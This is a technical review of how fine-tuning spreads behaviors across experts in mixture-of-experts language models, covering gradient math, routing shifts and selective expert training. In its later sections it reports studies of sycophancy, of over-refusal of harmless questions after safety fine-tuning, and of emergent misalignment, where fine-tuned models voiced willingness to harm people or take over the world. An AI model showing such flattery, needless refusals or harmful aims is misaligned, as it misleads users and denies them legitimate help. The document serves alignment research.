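If one expert handles unrelated tasks, changing all its weights can harm its performance on any of them. Before the routing weight is applied, the expert's output is a sum over neurons, $\sum_i a_i w_i$, where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $w_i$ is its output vector. Suppose an expert has two neurons, one for injuries and one for electronics, with activations $(2, 0)$ on "bruised" and $(0, 3)$ on "diode". If fine-tuning adds a vector $\delta$ to $w_1$ only, the output for "bruised" changes by $2\delta$ and the output for "diode" stays the same. If it also adds $\delta$ to $w_2$, the output for "diode" changes by $3\delta$, even though no training text mentioned electronics.

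LoRA makes the second outcome more likely because it usually changes the output vectors of all neurons. A rank-1 addition $BA$ to the matrix of output vectors, with $A = (1, 0.2)$, moves "bruised" by $2B$ and "diode" by $0.6B$. Restricting the update to the injury neuron would require setting the second entry of $A$ to zero.

Zhou and colleagues reported that only 28 to 40 percent of a domain's top neurons were exclusive to it. The rest also ranked near the top for at least one other domain, and even exclusive neurons can be active in other domains at a lower level. Across all neurons, only 10 to 24 percent scored at least twice as high for their strongest domain as for the next one, though 75 to 85 percent of those kept the same strongest domain on new text. Restricting an update to selected neurons should therefore reduce leakage, but probably won't prevent it.

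Zhou and colleagues showed in two experiments that the effect of removing neurons depends on which ones are removed. When they zeroed the top 10 percent of neurons for multiple-choice chat questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy on WinoGrande, a benchmark of two-option commonsense questions, fell from 70 to 49 percent, which is chance level. Removing the same number of low-scoring neurons left its accuracy at 72 percent. In the other experiment, they deleted half of the model's expert neurons. When they kept the half that mattered most across eleven domains, the model solved 4 percent of a set of basic programming problems. When they chose which half to keep using only free-text domains, it solved 67 percent and kept 80 percent of its multiple-choice performance.

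Choosing neurons before fine-tuning also assumes that their roles won't change much during it. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron importance rankings between successive released versions of two model families, OLMoE and Instella. The rankings changed most during supervised fine-tuning, with rank correlations of 0.97 for OLMoE and 0.85 for Instella, and barely changed in the later stages of post-training. Neither case involved narrow harmful data, and the importance scores identify neurons for subjects and formats. A neuron that matters for medical text may have nothing to do with whether the advice is good.

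## Which weights a fine-tuning update changes

Each step of ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how the loss on the training text would respond to a small change in that weight, and then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning does not choose neurons or experts in advance, so whether training on medical text can change an expert depends on the gradients of that expert's weights.

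### The gradient of one expert

Take one layer and write $h_t$ for the hidden state of training token $t$, $S_t$ for the set of experts that the router selects for it, and $s_{e,t}$ for the routing weight of expert $e$. As before, the layer's output for that token is

$$y_t = \sum_{e \in S_t} s_{e,t}\, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h_t)$$

The weights of expert $e$, written $\theta_e$, can affect the loss $L$ only through the tokens that the expert processes. By the chain rule,

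$$\nabla_{\theta_e} L = \sum_{t \,:\, e \in S_t} s_{e,t}\, J_{e,t}^{\top}\, \delta_t$$

Here $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at token $t$, and $J_{e,t}$ is the matrix of derivatives of the expert's output with respect to its own weights. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) derive the same result as an average over tokens.

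If no training token selects the expert, the sum is empty and the gradient is exactly zero. A LoRA addition to that expert normally starts at zero and stays there. In full fine-tuning, an optimizer with weight decay may still shrink the expert's weights slightly. In a dense layer, by contrast, every token contributes:

$$\nabla_{\theta} L = \sum_{t} J_t^{\top}\, \delta_t$$

In the four-expert example, training on "dose" gives expert 2 a gradient scaled by 0.73 and expert 1 a gradient scaled by 0.27, while experts 3 and 4 get no gradient. Prompt tokens also contribute to the experts' gradients, even if the loss covers only the answers. Answer tokens read the prompt through attention, so the loss depends on the experts' outputs for prompt tokens in every layer but the last.

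The same formula shows how much a change matters elsewhere. Suppose training takes one plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on token $t$ alone. Through expert $e$, the layer's output for another token $u$ with an unchanged hidden state then changes by approximately

$$\Delta y_u \approx -\eta\; s_{e,u}\, s_{e,t}\; J_{e,u} J_{e,t}^{\top}\, \delta_t$$

The expert's routing weight for the training token scales the update to the expert, and its routing weight for the other token scales how much that update changes the other token's output. For expert 2, with "dose" as the training token and "clause" as the other, the product of the two weights is $0.73 \times 0.38 \approx 0.28$. In a dense layer, this product would be replaced by 1. The factor $J_{e,u} J_{e,t}^{\top}$ is large when the two tokens depend on the same weights inside the expert, and small when they activate different neurons, as "bruised"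 and "diode" did.

He and colleagues stress how little training a rarely used expert gets. If the router selects an expert for a fraction $p$ of tokens, its average gradient is scaled by $p$, and it gets only about $Tp$ gradient contributions over $T$ training tokens. In their runs, ordinary routed experts had smaller gradients than experts set to run on every token. But they trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. An expert whose gradients are steadily a hundred times smaller than another's can still take steps of about the same size, so light use protects an expert's weights much less than no use does.

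Experts that run on every token receive gradients from every domain in the training data. He and colleagues kept two experts per layer always active during fine-tuning, then tested the models with the router free to skip those two, like any other expert. Accuracy on mathematics fell in both models tested, which suggests that the two experts held much of what the models had learned, although some of the drop may come from running the models differently from how they were trained. Storing updates in always-active experts helps a model learn a task but makes its behaviors harder to isolate.

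### How a change reaches other text

A behavior learned on medical text can reach a contract in four ways:

- Both texts use some of the same experts, so a change to those experts reaches both.
- The run may train weights that every token uses: attention, the token embeddings, normalization, the final prediction matrix or shared experts.
- The run may train the router. The same matrix scores medical and legal tokens, so an update can send contract tokens to different experts or change their routing weights.
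- Changed hidden states can alter routing in later layers. If a changed expert in layer 3 shifts the hidden state of "clause", the router in layer 4 may select other experts for it, even if that router's own weights are frozen.

The last of these only amplifies leakage that has already begun. Once a changed weight has affected one of the contract's tokens, the router can send the contract's tokens to changed experts that they would not have used before fine-tuning, so measuring overlap on the original model may underestimate it.

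### An example with eight experts

The following numbers are invented. A layer has eight experts, A to H, and selects two per token. The table gives the fraction of tokens for which the router selects each expert, so each row adds up to 2.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other text | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

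Training changes experts A to E and leaves F, G and H unchanged. On the other text, the changed experts receive $0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.4$ of the 2 selections per token, or 70 percent. Most of that comes from expert A, which is active on nearly everything. Freezing A and training the rest reduces the changed experts' share to 0.5 of the 2 selections, or 25 percent.

The 70 percent figure is based on counting all changed experts equally, which is a fair approximation if AdamW moves them by similar amounts. With plain gradient steps and equal routing weights, an expert's share of the leakage would be roughly proportional to the product of its two rates. That product is 0.81 for A and between 0.02 and 0.05 for each of the others, so A would account for 87 percent of the leakage.

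If expert A is frozen, experts B to E have to learn the behavior alone and will probably change more. Even at 25 percent, the average token of the other text would still pass through 24 changed experts in a model with 48 such layers. If the run also trained attention, every token of the other text would pass through changed weights in every layer, whether or not expert A was frozen.

Selection rates also don't measure importance. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues, 2026) examines three "super experts" in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are early-layer experts that occasionally produce extremely large outputs. The router sends them between 0.1 and 1.3 times an even share of tokens. Removing these three of the model's 6,144 experts stopped it from giving readable answers on a classification task. A fine-tuning run that changed one of them could affect all kinds of text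 while barely raising the percentage in a calculation like the one above.

### How fine-tuning shifts routing

The example assumes that the rates in the table stay fixed, but in real models they change. If routing shifts during training, expert F may start to receive training tokens and change too.

Routing can shift without any change to the model's weights. Aleksandrov and colleagues froze Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b and used three methods to adapt them to label online comments. One rewrote the instruction in plain language, another placed learned vectors before the input, and the third supplied learned vectors to attention in every layer. They compared which experts processed the words of the same comments before and after. The rewritten instruction shifted a few percent of selections to different experts, and the learned vectors shifted two to four times as many on average. These figures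 understate the change for individual tokens because they compare each expert's total use, where opposite changes cancel out.

In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) fine-tuned Mixtral on 20,000 coding examples and OLMoE on 37,000 clinical guidelines, applying LoRA to the attention matrices, the experts, or both. They describe freezing the router as a key part of this approach, so shifts in expert use should come from changes in the hidden states. They measured how often each expert ran on the training data in each fine-tuned model and compared this with the original model.

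Training attention alone shifted routing the most, and training the experts alone shifted it the least. In runs that trained attention, the shifts were largest in the first 4 and last 8 of Mixtral's 32 layers, and in the first 3 and last 5 of OLMoE's 16. Training only the experts produced smaller shifts, spread more evenly across the layers. Wang, Li and Li explain that changes to attention alter the routers' inputs, and that these alterations build up from layer to layer. Changes to the experts also reach later routers through the residual stream, so training only the experts reduces these routing shifts but doesn't prevent them.

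The study has two limitations as evidence about isolation. It measured routing only on the kind of text used for training, so it doesn't show whether routing on unrelated text changed as much. Each model also had its own dataset, so the larger differences between the three setups in OLMoE could be due to the model or to the medical data.

Ordinary fine-tuning also makes routers select some experts more often. *RA-MoE* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for several languages, found that experts identified as relevant to the task received a growing share of selections during training, even without the paper's method for encouraging this. He and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning moved the routers' probabilities far from those of the original model. Their method hardly changed routing, and after fine-tuning on general instructions without any mathematics, it preserved more of the model's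 original mathematical ability than ordinary fine-tuning did. The two methods differ in other ways, so stable routing may not be the reason. Routing can change substantially outside language models too. In *AME-TS* (2026), the routing consistency of a standard mixture-of-experts model for forecasting time series fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 during fine-tuning.

These results weaken the suggestion in *OpenMoE* that fine-tuning leaves routing much as it was.

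Training can even remove the specialization that was supposed to keep contexts apart. Bar Joseph, Arvatz and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, trained two models further on a mixture of about 60 percent Hebrew and 40 percent English. One was Qwen3-30B-A3B and the other was Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model from NVIDIA with 128 routed experts and one shared expert per mixture-of-experts layer. They scored each expert by its average routing weights $a$ on the two languages:

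$$\mathrm{LSI}_e = \frac{a_e^{\text{Hebrew}} - a_e^{\text{English}}}{a_e^{\text{Hebrew}} + a_e^{\text{English}}}$$

An expert counts as language-specific if its score is above 0.1 or below −0.1, meaning it gets at least 22 percent more weight in one language than in the other. The rest count as shared.

| Model | Hebrew-specific | English-specific | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 28 | 44 | 56 |
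| After continued pre-training | 22 | 19 | 87 |
| Nemotron, original | 18 | 16 | 94 |
| After continued pre-training | 0 | 1 | 127 |
| After supervised fine-tuning only | 2 | 3 | 123 |

Continued pre-training means further training on ordinary text, and supervised fine-tuning uses example answers. Both replaced language-specific experts with shared ones.

The counts need careful interpretation because Bar Joseph and colleagues averaged each expert's score across layers by expert number, so each of Qwen3's 128 scores combines 48 unrelated experts. This averaging tends to hide specialization both before and after training. Their measurements within single layers avoid this problem and also show a change. In the last layers of the original models, Hebrew tokens were concentrated in a few experts. After continued pre-training, they were spread across the experts more evenly than English tokens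 in most layers.

The load-balancing loss contributed to this. Without it, routing stayed closer to the original, and the model adapted less well to Hebrew. A fine-tuning run without a balancing loss might therefore shift routing less. The researchers used a tenth of the usual strength because the usual setting made the training loss jump early on. The experiment shows that experts that separate two contexts before training may not separate them afterward. A behavior taught in Hebrew could then reach English through an expert that English hardly used when training began. The experiment doesn't show that narrow fine-tuning would merge experts in the same way, because its training data contained both languages and narrow fine-tuning typically uses one kind of text.

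Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change a router unevenly. In *A Provably Effective Method for Pruning Experts in Fine-tuned Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove for a simplified two-class model that fine-tuning lengthens the router vectors (rows of the router's matrix) of experts that learn task-relevant features more than those of other experts. In an image model fine-tuned on a small set of photographs, they deleted the 75 percent of experts whose router vectors had grown least. After some further training, accuracy was within 1 percentage point of the full model's. This supports localization, at least for simple image tasks. They didn't test how the remaining experts behaved on unrelated images, so the result doesn't bear on isolation.

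### Training only the router

A model's outputs can change even if every expert stays exactly as it was. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the gradient of the loss for one token with respect to an expert's score $g_e$:

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial g_{e,t}} = \mathbf{1}\{e \in S_t\}\; s_{e,t}\; \delta_t \cdot \big(\mathrm{FFN}_e(h_t) - y_t\big)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{e \in S_t\}$ is 1 if the router selected expert $e$ and 0 otherwise. If moving the layer's output toward expert $e$'s output would lower the loss, training raises the expert's score. The formula applies when the softmax covers only the selected experts. In OLMoE, the softmax covers all experts, so unselected experts also get a gradient on their scores, because these scores affect every expert's routing weight.

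Updating a router row changes its expert's score for many tokens besides the one trained on. The row's gradient is a multiple of the training token's hidden state $h_t$, so a step on token $t$ changes the expert's score for another token $u$ in proportion to $h_t \cdot h_u$. This product is rarely close to zero because the hidden states in a layer have much in common. The rows of different experts move by different multiples, which can change how the router ranks experts for tokens unrelated to the training text.

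Yoon and colleagues first measured how much the choice of experts matters. At the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they replaced the router's selection for a token with 32 alternative sets of eight experts and recorded the probability the model gave to the next token of a correct mathematical solution. On the hardest 7 percent of tokens, that probability averaged 40 percent with the router's choice and 61 percent with the best alternative. Picking the best of 32 alternatives with hindsight exaggerates what any router could achieve, but the frozen experts can evidently produce quite different predictions depending on which of them run.

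The researchers then trained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters. They used about 2,000 correct solutions to hard mathematics problems and trained only on tokens with a loss above 0.1, meaning the model gave the right token a probability below about 90 percent. For each of these tokens, they sampled alternative sets of experts and, if one gave a lower loss, trained the router to prefer it.

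Both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b then did slightly better on two sets of competition problems. The metric was the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts is correct. The updated models scored higher for most values of $K$, but the confidence bands separated over only part of the range. Yoon and colleagues present this as a minimal demonstration that changing the router alone can change a model's output.

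The update also affected tokens it was not aimed at. On easy tokens, where the alternative sets gave the right token an average probability above 90 percent, the router picked the best of the tested sets 42.7 percent of the time before the update and 27.0 percent after it, on the same texts. The right token's probability fell only from 99.5 to 99.4 percent, because nearly any set of experts does well on easy tokens. The same amount of rerouting could matter more where several continuations are plausible, as in open-ended advice, but Yoon and colleagues tested the updated router only on mathematics.

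Aleksandrov and colleagues also tried router training on the comment-labelling task, and it recovered most of the gain their other methods achieved. But imposing an adapted model's expert selections on the original model recovered little of the gain. Those selections suited the adapted model's altered hidden states, so they may have fit the original model poorly. Either way, comparing expert selections before and after fine-tuning does not show how much of a new behavior comes from the routing.

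## What fine-tuning selected experts has shown

Ordinary fine-tuning changes any expert that the training tokens use, but an experimenter can also decide in advance which experts may change. Several groups have done this, mostly to make fine-tuning cheaper or to protect a model's existing skills. The usual procedure is:

1. Run some of the task's text through the model and score each expert's relevance to the task.
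2. Select the highest-scoring experts in each layer.
3. Freeze all other weights, including attention, shared experts and the routers.
4. Train on the task.

Fine-tuning only selected experts confines the weight changes to those experts, but the frozen experts still run during and after training, so the model can still use them for the task. A trained behavior can reach other text in four ways, and this procedure prevents two of them by leaving the router and the weights that every token uses unchanged. The behavior can still spread because other text can use the selected experts, and because their changed outputs can alter routing in later layers.

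### Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning

The procedure goes back to Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, most of whom worked at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They called it Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning. In one version, an expert's relevance is its share of the layer's selections on a sample of the task's text:

$$r_e = \frac{n_e}{k\,n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the sample, $n_e$ is the number that the router sends to expert $e$, and $k$ is the number of experts per token, so the scores in a layer add up to 1. The method selects experts in descending order of score until their combined score reaches a threshold $p$, which was 0.2 in the main experiments. If the top scores are 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05, it selects those three experts, which receive 21 percent of the router's selections on the task. The other 79 percent go to frozen experts. Another version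 uses average routing weights instead of counts, with a threshold of 0.1.

The experiments used only DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Each layer of this model has 64 routed experts and 2 shared experts, and each token goes to 6 of the routed ones. The method trained an average of 2 to 15 experts per layer, depending on the task. With selection by counts, it trained 1.4 billion of the model's 15.7 billion parameters.

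The training tasks were mathematics, Python programming and four narrow jobs: converting household commands into a structured format, summarizing customer-service calls, predicting court judgments and translating Cherokee. Seven other benchmarks, covering knowledge, common sense and instruction following, measured general ability.

| Weights trained | Average task score | Average general ability |
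|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| All | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LoRA on nearly all matrices | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| Selected experts, by counts | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Selected experts, by routing weight | 50.2 | 60.6 |
| Shared experts only | 47.4 | 61.2 |

Training the selected experts nearly matched full fine-tuning on task performance and lost less general ability. In these runs, half the training data was general text meant to preserve existing abilities. Without it, the gap in general ability widened, with average scores of 62.3 after training the experts selected by counts, 58.5 after full fine-tuning and 55.0 after LoRA. When the training data covered only the four narrow jobs, mathematics and programming scores averaged 39.7 after training selected experts, 31.5 after full fine-tuning and 28.1 after LoRA, compared with 40.5 for the original model.

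It is less clear how much the choice of experts matters. Training the same number of randomly chosen experts instead lowered the average task score by only 2.8 points, from 49.4 to 46.6, so random experts still produced about 13 of the 15.8 points of improvement. Cherokee translation accounted for most of the loss, with a drop of 13.5 points. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar comparison in models that process more than text. Selected experts did better than random ones overall, most clearly in mathematics and medicine, but other sets of experts worked well enough in some domains. A skill can therefore end up in a few experts because the experimenter trained only those, even if they had no special role in it before.

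Wang, Chen and colleagues justify their method by observing that different tasks use different experts. The six most-used experts in a layer were nearly identical for two samples from the same task and hardly overlapped for samples from different tasks. *The Illusion of Specialization* seems to contradict this, since it found a standing committee of experts shared across domains in the same model. But it mostly measured the last token of multiple-choice prompts, while Wang, Chen and colleagues used whole texts that differed in language and format as well as subject. Both differences would lower the overlap they found. Texts on two ordinary English subjects would probably share more experts than Cherokee text and customer-service calls do.

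### Using the router to find the experts

*TEXAS* (2026) points out that an expert can run often on a task without helping with it, so it compares the experts that run on examples the model solves with those that run on examples it fails. In *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that load balancing keeps the original router from choosing the most useful experts. They first train only the routers on the task, then fine-tune the experts that the retrained routers select most often.

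The fine-tuning targeted context faithfulness, the tendency to answer from the text in the prompt even when it contradicts what the model learned earlier. In one example, the passage says that Paul was the first person to step onto the moon, so the faithful answer is "Paul". Context faithfulness is closer to a disposition than mathematics or translation is, because it concerns how a model treats its sources on any subject.

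In each layer, Bai and colleagues trained as many experts as the model activates per token, which is 8 of 64 in OLMoE. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one on NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages that contradict well-known facts.

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning | Experts found by router training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
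| OLMoE | 28.1 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27.4 | 91.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 42.8 | 90.4 | 88.1 | 90.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 16.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |

Across the four models and five datasets, the new method beat full fine-tuning and Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning in 17 of 20 comparisons each. The margins were usually under 3 points, and the paper gives no error bars. The number of experts trained mattered little. In OLMoE, training one expert per layer gave 87.5 percent, and training eight gave 90.5 percent.

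Bai and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that these models contain experts for context faithfulness. Retraining only OLMoE's routers raised its NQ-Swap score from 28.1 to 76.4 percent. Blocking the identified experts then cut the score by 73.2 percent, while blocking the same number of experts favored by the original router lowered it less. But the retrained router relies most on the identified experts, so blocking them should lower the score most whatever their role. Some of the improvement may also come from the form of the answers. On one ordinary set of reading questions, OLMoE's answers matched exactly only 26.6 percent of the time but scored 49.4 on word overlap (F1), which suggests that many contained the right words along with others. The same procedure also worked about as well on a benchmark that doesn't depend on a passage, so the experts may be the ones that suit whatever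 task the router is trained on.

Two results concern text unlike the training data. After training on NQ-Swap, accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU fell by different amounts:

| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | Selected experts | Routers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 50.5 | 32.1 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 55.7 | 46.0 | 54.1 | 55.5 |

Training selected experts did much less harm than full fine-tuning, but OLMoE still lost 7 points. The cause isn't clear from the scores. The model may have forgotten facts, picked up a habit of giving short answers, or begun to look for answers in questions that come without a passage. Only the last would be leakage of the trained disposition.

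Models with routers trained on one dataset also did better on the other datasets, even though each dataset had its own recognizable pattern of use among the identified experts. If the trained behavior were flattery, this kind of spread would be leakage. The evidence is limited because the transfer test changed only the routers and every dataset consisted of questions about a passage.

*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) applied the same procedure to user preferences, such as a formal or casual style. Training the router gave most of the improvement in Qwen3-30B-A3B, while training the experts mattered more in Mixtral. In OLMoE and Qwen3, more than 80 percent of the features found in the trained models but not in the originals were active mainly on the instruction that states the preference, not on the response.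 The models seem to have learned largely to recognize a requested preference, so the behavior could stay out of prompts that don't request one. The three benchmarks all supply a preference or a user's history, so they don't test what happens without either.

### Repairing safety training

Training can also improve a behavior without fully correcting the experts that cause the problem. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests that had got past their original safety training. Full fine-tuning raised the share of harmless responses in OLMoE to between 99 and 100 percent. When the researchers made the fine-tuned model use the original model's expert selections while it read the prompts, the share fell to between 54 and 61 percent. Much of the improvement had come from sending these prompts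 to different experts, and the weak experts were only partly repaired.

RASA compares expert use on requests that the model refuses with expert use on versions that get past its refusals. With the routers frozen, it trains the experts that are more active on the latter. It then trains the routers to route both kinds of request alike, and repeats the cycle. When the original expert selections were restored, models trained this way still gave harmless responses 94 to 96 percent of the time. The comparison with full fine-tuning somewhat favors RASA, because full fine-tuning had shifted routing five to nine times as far, so restoring the old selections disrupted the fully fine-tuned model more.

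Undoing the changes to RASA's selected experts cut the share of harmless responses from 100 to 31 percent, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92 percent. But RASA had trained only selected experts, so most of the random ones had changed little or not at all. A more informative test copied just the repaired experts into the original model, which raised the share from 10 to 74 percent. The new refusals evidently depend mostly on these experts and only partly on the retrained routers.

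There may be many of these experts. The paper describes selecting the top 10 to 15 percent in each layer, but its layer-by-layer count for OLMoE totals 234 to 265 different experts over all of training, with 86 to 96 percent of them in the first four layers. Those layers have 256 experts, so by that count training would have changed at least 200 of them, and nearly every token of any text would pass through changed experts.

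Liang and colleagues also tested harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The original Qwen3-30B-A3B refused 5 percent of them. It refused 9 to 24 percent after RASA, depending on the training set, and 50 to 97 percent after full fine-tuning. Selecting experts therefore caused far fewer new refusals of harmless questions in Qwen3 than full fine-tuning did, but it still caused some. In OLMoE the rate started at 17 percent and ended between 12 and 24 percent. In one OLMoE run without the router step, the rate was 12 points higher. Liang and colleagues explain that the changed experts alter the hidden states that routers take as input, so more harmless questions are routed to experts that have learned to refuse.

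### Sycophancy in a few components

Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *THESIS-MoE*, studied a disposition that models already had. Sycophancy here means changing an answer to match a belief that the user has stated. The researchers used about 8,200 multiple-choice items, each with a version that contains the user's opinion and a neutral version. For each version, the score $s$ is the model's raw score (logit) for the option that agrees with the user minus its score for the other option. The effect of the opinion, called the belief push, is

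$$\Delta = s(\text{with opinion}) - s(\text{neutral})$$

If $s$ is 1.0 with the opinion and −0.5 without it, the push is 1.5. A model that would have chosen the agreeing option anyway has a push near zero, so agreement alone doesn't count as sycophancy.

To find the components responsible, the researchers swapped internal activations between the two versions. A component counted if inserting its neutral activation reduced the push and inserting its opinion-laden activation into the neutral version created one, both more strongly than in a control component of the same type. All the selected components were in the upper half of the network:

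| Model | Attention blocks | Mixture-of-experts blocks | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Granite | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Five is a small share of OLMoE's 1,024 experts, but in every model more attention blocks than expert blocks passed the test, and every token uses attention. No individual experts were identified in Qwen1.5-MoE, which Hassani and colleagues attribute to its shared experts. These run on every token, so comparing which experts are selected can't detect them. The sycophancy was localized to some extent in parts of the network that are used for every subject, regardless of routing.

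The researchers then edited these components as the model answered, without changing its original weights. One method subtracts only as much of the sycophantic direction $\hat d$ as a component's output $o$ contains:

$$o \leftarrow o - c\,\langle o, \hat d\rangle\,\hat d$$

With $c = 1$, the edit completely removes that direction from an output and does not change outputs that lack it. Another method trains small gates that set the strength of the intervention. For comparison, the researchers also subtracted a constant amount and tried steering the router away from experts associated with the user's belief. The table shows the share of the belief push that each edit removed.

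| Edit | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the router | 39% | 23% | 41% |
| Constant subtraction | 42% | 31% | 38% |
| Conditional subtraction | 77% | 87% | 60% |
| Trained gates | 90% | 63% | 32% |

Steering the router also reduced school mathematics scores to 68 to 85 percent of their original level. The two conditional methods kept these scores at 92 percent or more, but MMLU scores fell to 80 to 89 percent, lower than with constant subtraction. Hassani and colleagues conclude that sycophancy depends more on what components compute than on which experts run, which fits the evidence that routing in aligned models follows topic more than behavior.

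All the edits acted only on the token where the model chooses its answer, so the results may not carry over to flattery in a long reply. The models had also learned this tendency in their general training. Narrow fine-tuning on flattering feedback could store it elsewhere, especially if the run freezes the attention weights.

### Kept ability and isolation

In the studies so far, training selected experts has consistently preserved other skills better than full fine-tuning. That is not evidence that behaviors are isolated, because a model can keep its skills and still carry a new disposition into every subject. For example, a model that learned to flatter amateur poets could also praise weak business plans while answering chemistry questions as well as before. A multiple-choice test would miss this change because it gives the model no opportunity to flatter.

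In Expert-Specialized Fine-Tuning, training only the two shared experts in each layer lowered average general ability from 62.4 to 61.2, while training only a few selected routed experts lowered it to 61.5. The benchmark scores were nearly the same even though every token uses the shared experts.

In Liang and colleagues' work, training largely preserved one model's skills but did not isolate the change in its behavior. After Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on all three kinds of difficult request, its MMLU accuracy rose from 74 to 81 percent and its scores on four other benchmarks fell by at most 2 points, but its refusals of harmless questions rose from 5 to 24 percent.

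Among these studies, that was the most direct test of whether a trained disposition appears where it shouldn't. But the harmless questions were designed to resemble harmful ones, so the test measured leakage to nearby contexts, not to unrelated ones such as recipes or tax returns. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested only skills. Bai and colleagues tested MMLU and other questions about passages. Hassani and colleagues checked neutral versions of their questions, but their edits were meant to remove a disposition, not teach one.

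Fine-tuning only selected experts probably still affects unrelated text. If a run changed 5 of the 64 routed experts in each of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 26 mixture-of-experts layers, and unrelated text used all 64 evenly, a token of that text would pass through about 12 changed experts on average.

Fine-tuning selected experts on misaligned data comes closer to a direct test of whether routing isolates behaviors, but a mild disposition such as flattery would work too. An experimenter could train selected experts on flattering feedback about poems, then ask open-ended questions about unrelated subjects and rate the answers for flattery. The experimenter could also train random experts, the shared experts and the whole model on the same data. Each version would need to flatter new poems equally before the comparison, because a version that learned less flattery would also show less of it on unrelated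 subjects.

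## Whether misaligned behavior spreads less in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers have already tested for emergent misalignment, a broad harmfulness much worse than flattery. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of questions unrelated to programming. Some of those answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world.

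The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions behind the 20 percent figure afterward, because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on the 48 questions fixed in advance. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, 7.5 percent of answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent after training on secure code. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) gives a rate of about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. OpenAI has not published the architecture of either model, so these results do not show whether dense or mixture-of-experts models are more prone to the effect.

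*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a strict definition of emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning must cause an increase in misaligned behavior, and the increase must not be merely a loss of ability. It must also appear on prompts outside the training domain, in responses whose content is outside that domain too. The definition excludes a model fine-tuned on insecure code that inserts such code into an answer about cooking, because it is repeating its training task. It also excludes a model that answers in gibberish, because it has only lost ability.

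### Three models with different routing

The most direct evidence on sparse routing comes from *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 workshop paper. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral 8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, then measured misalignment with tests from earlier studies. Models with sparser routing showed less misalignment, and the researchers suggest sparsity as a way to contain it. They also fine-tuned specific experts on misaligned data, which is close to the test missing from the studies of selected experts, but the abstract doesn't report the result.

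A correlation across three models is weak evidence. Even if misalignment rose perfectly in step with the share of active experts, that order would occur by chance one time in six. The models also differ in more than routing. Ranking them by active parameters gives the same order as ranking them by sparsity, Mixtral is the oldest of the three, and a different company did the safety training for each.

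### A null result in Nemotron

A ten-day project in January 2026 tested NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, which combines attention with Mamba layers that carry information along the text in a compressed running state. The experimenters trained four versions, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of either insecure or secure code. They saved 34 checkpoints during training and collected 1,200 answers to 24 questions from each checkpoint and from the original model, for a total of 42,000 answers.

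The highest rate of misaligned answers at any checkpoint was 7 out of 1,200 (0.6 percent), midway through LoRA training on insecure code, and it fell to 1 out of 1,200 by the end. These rates make an effect like the one in GPT-4o unlikely, even when compared with the 6 percent figure.

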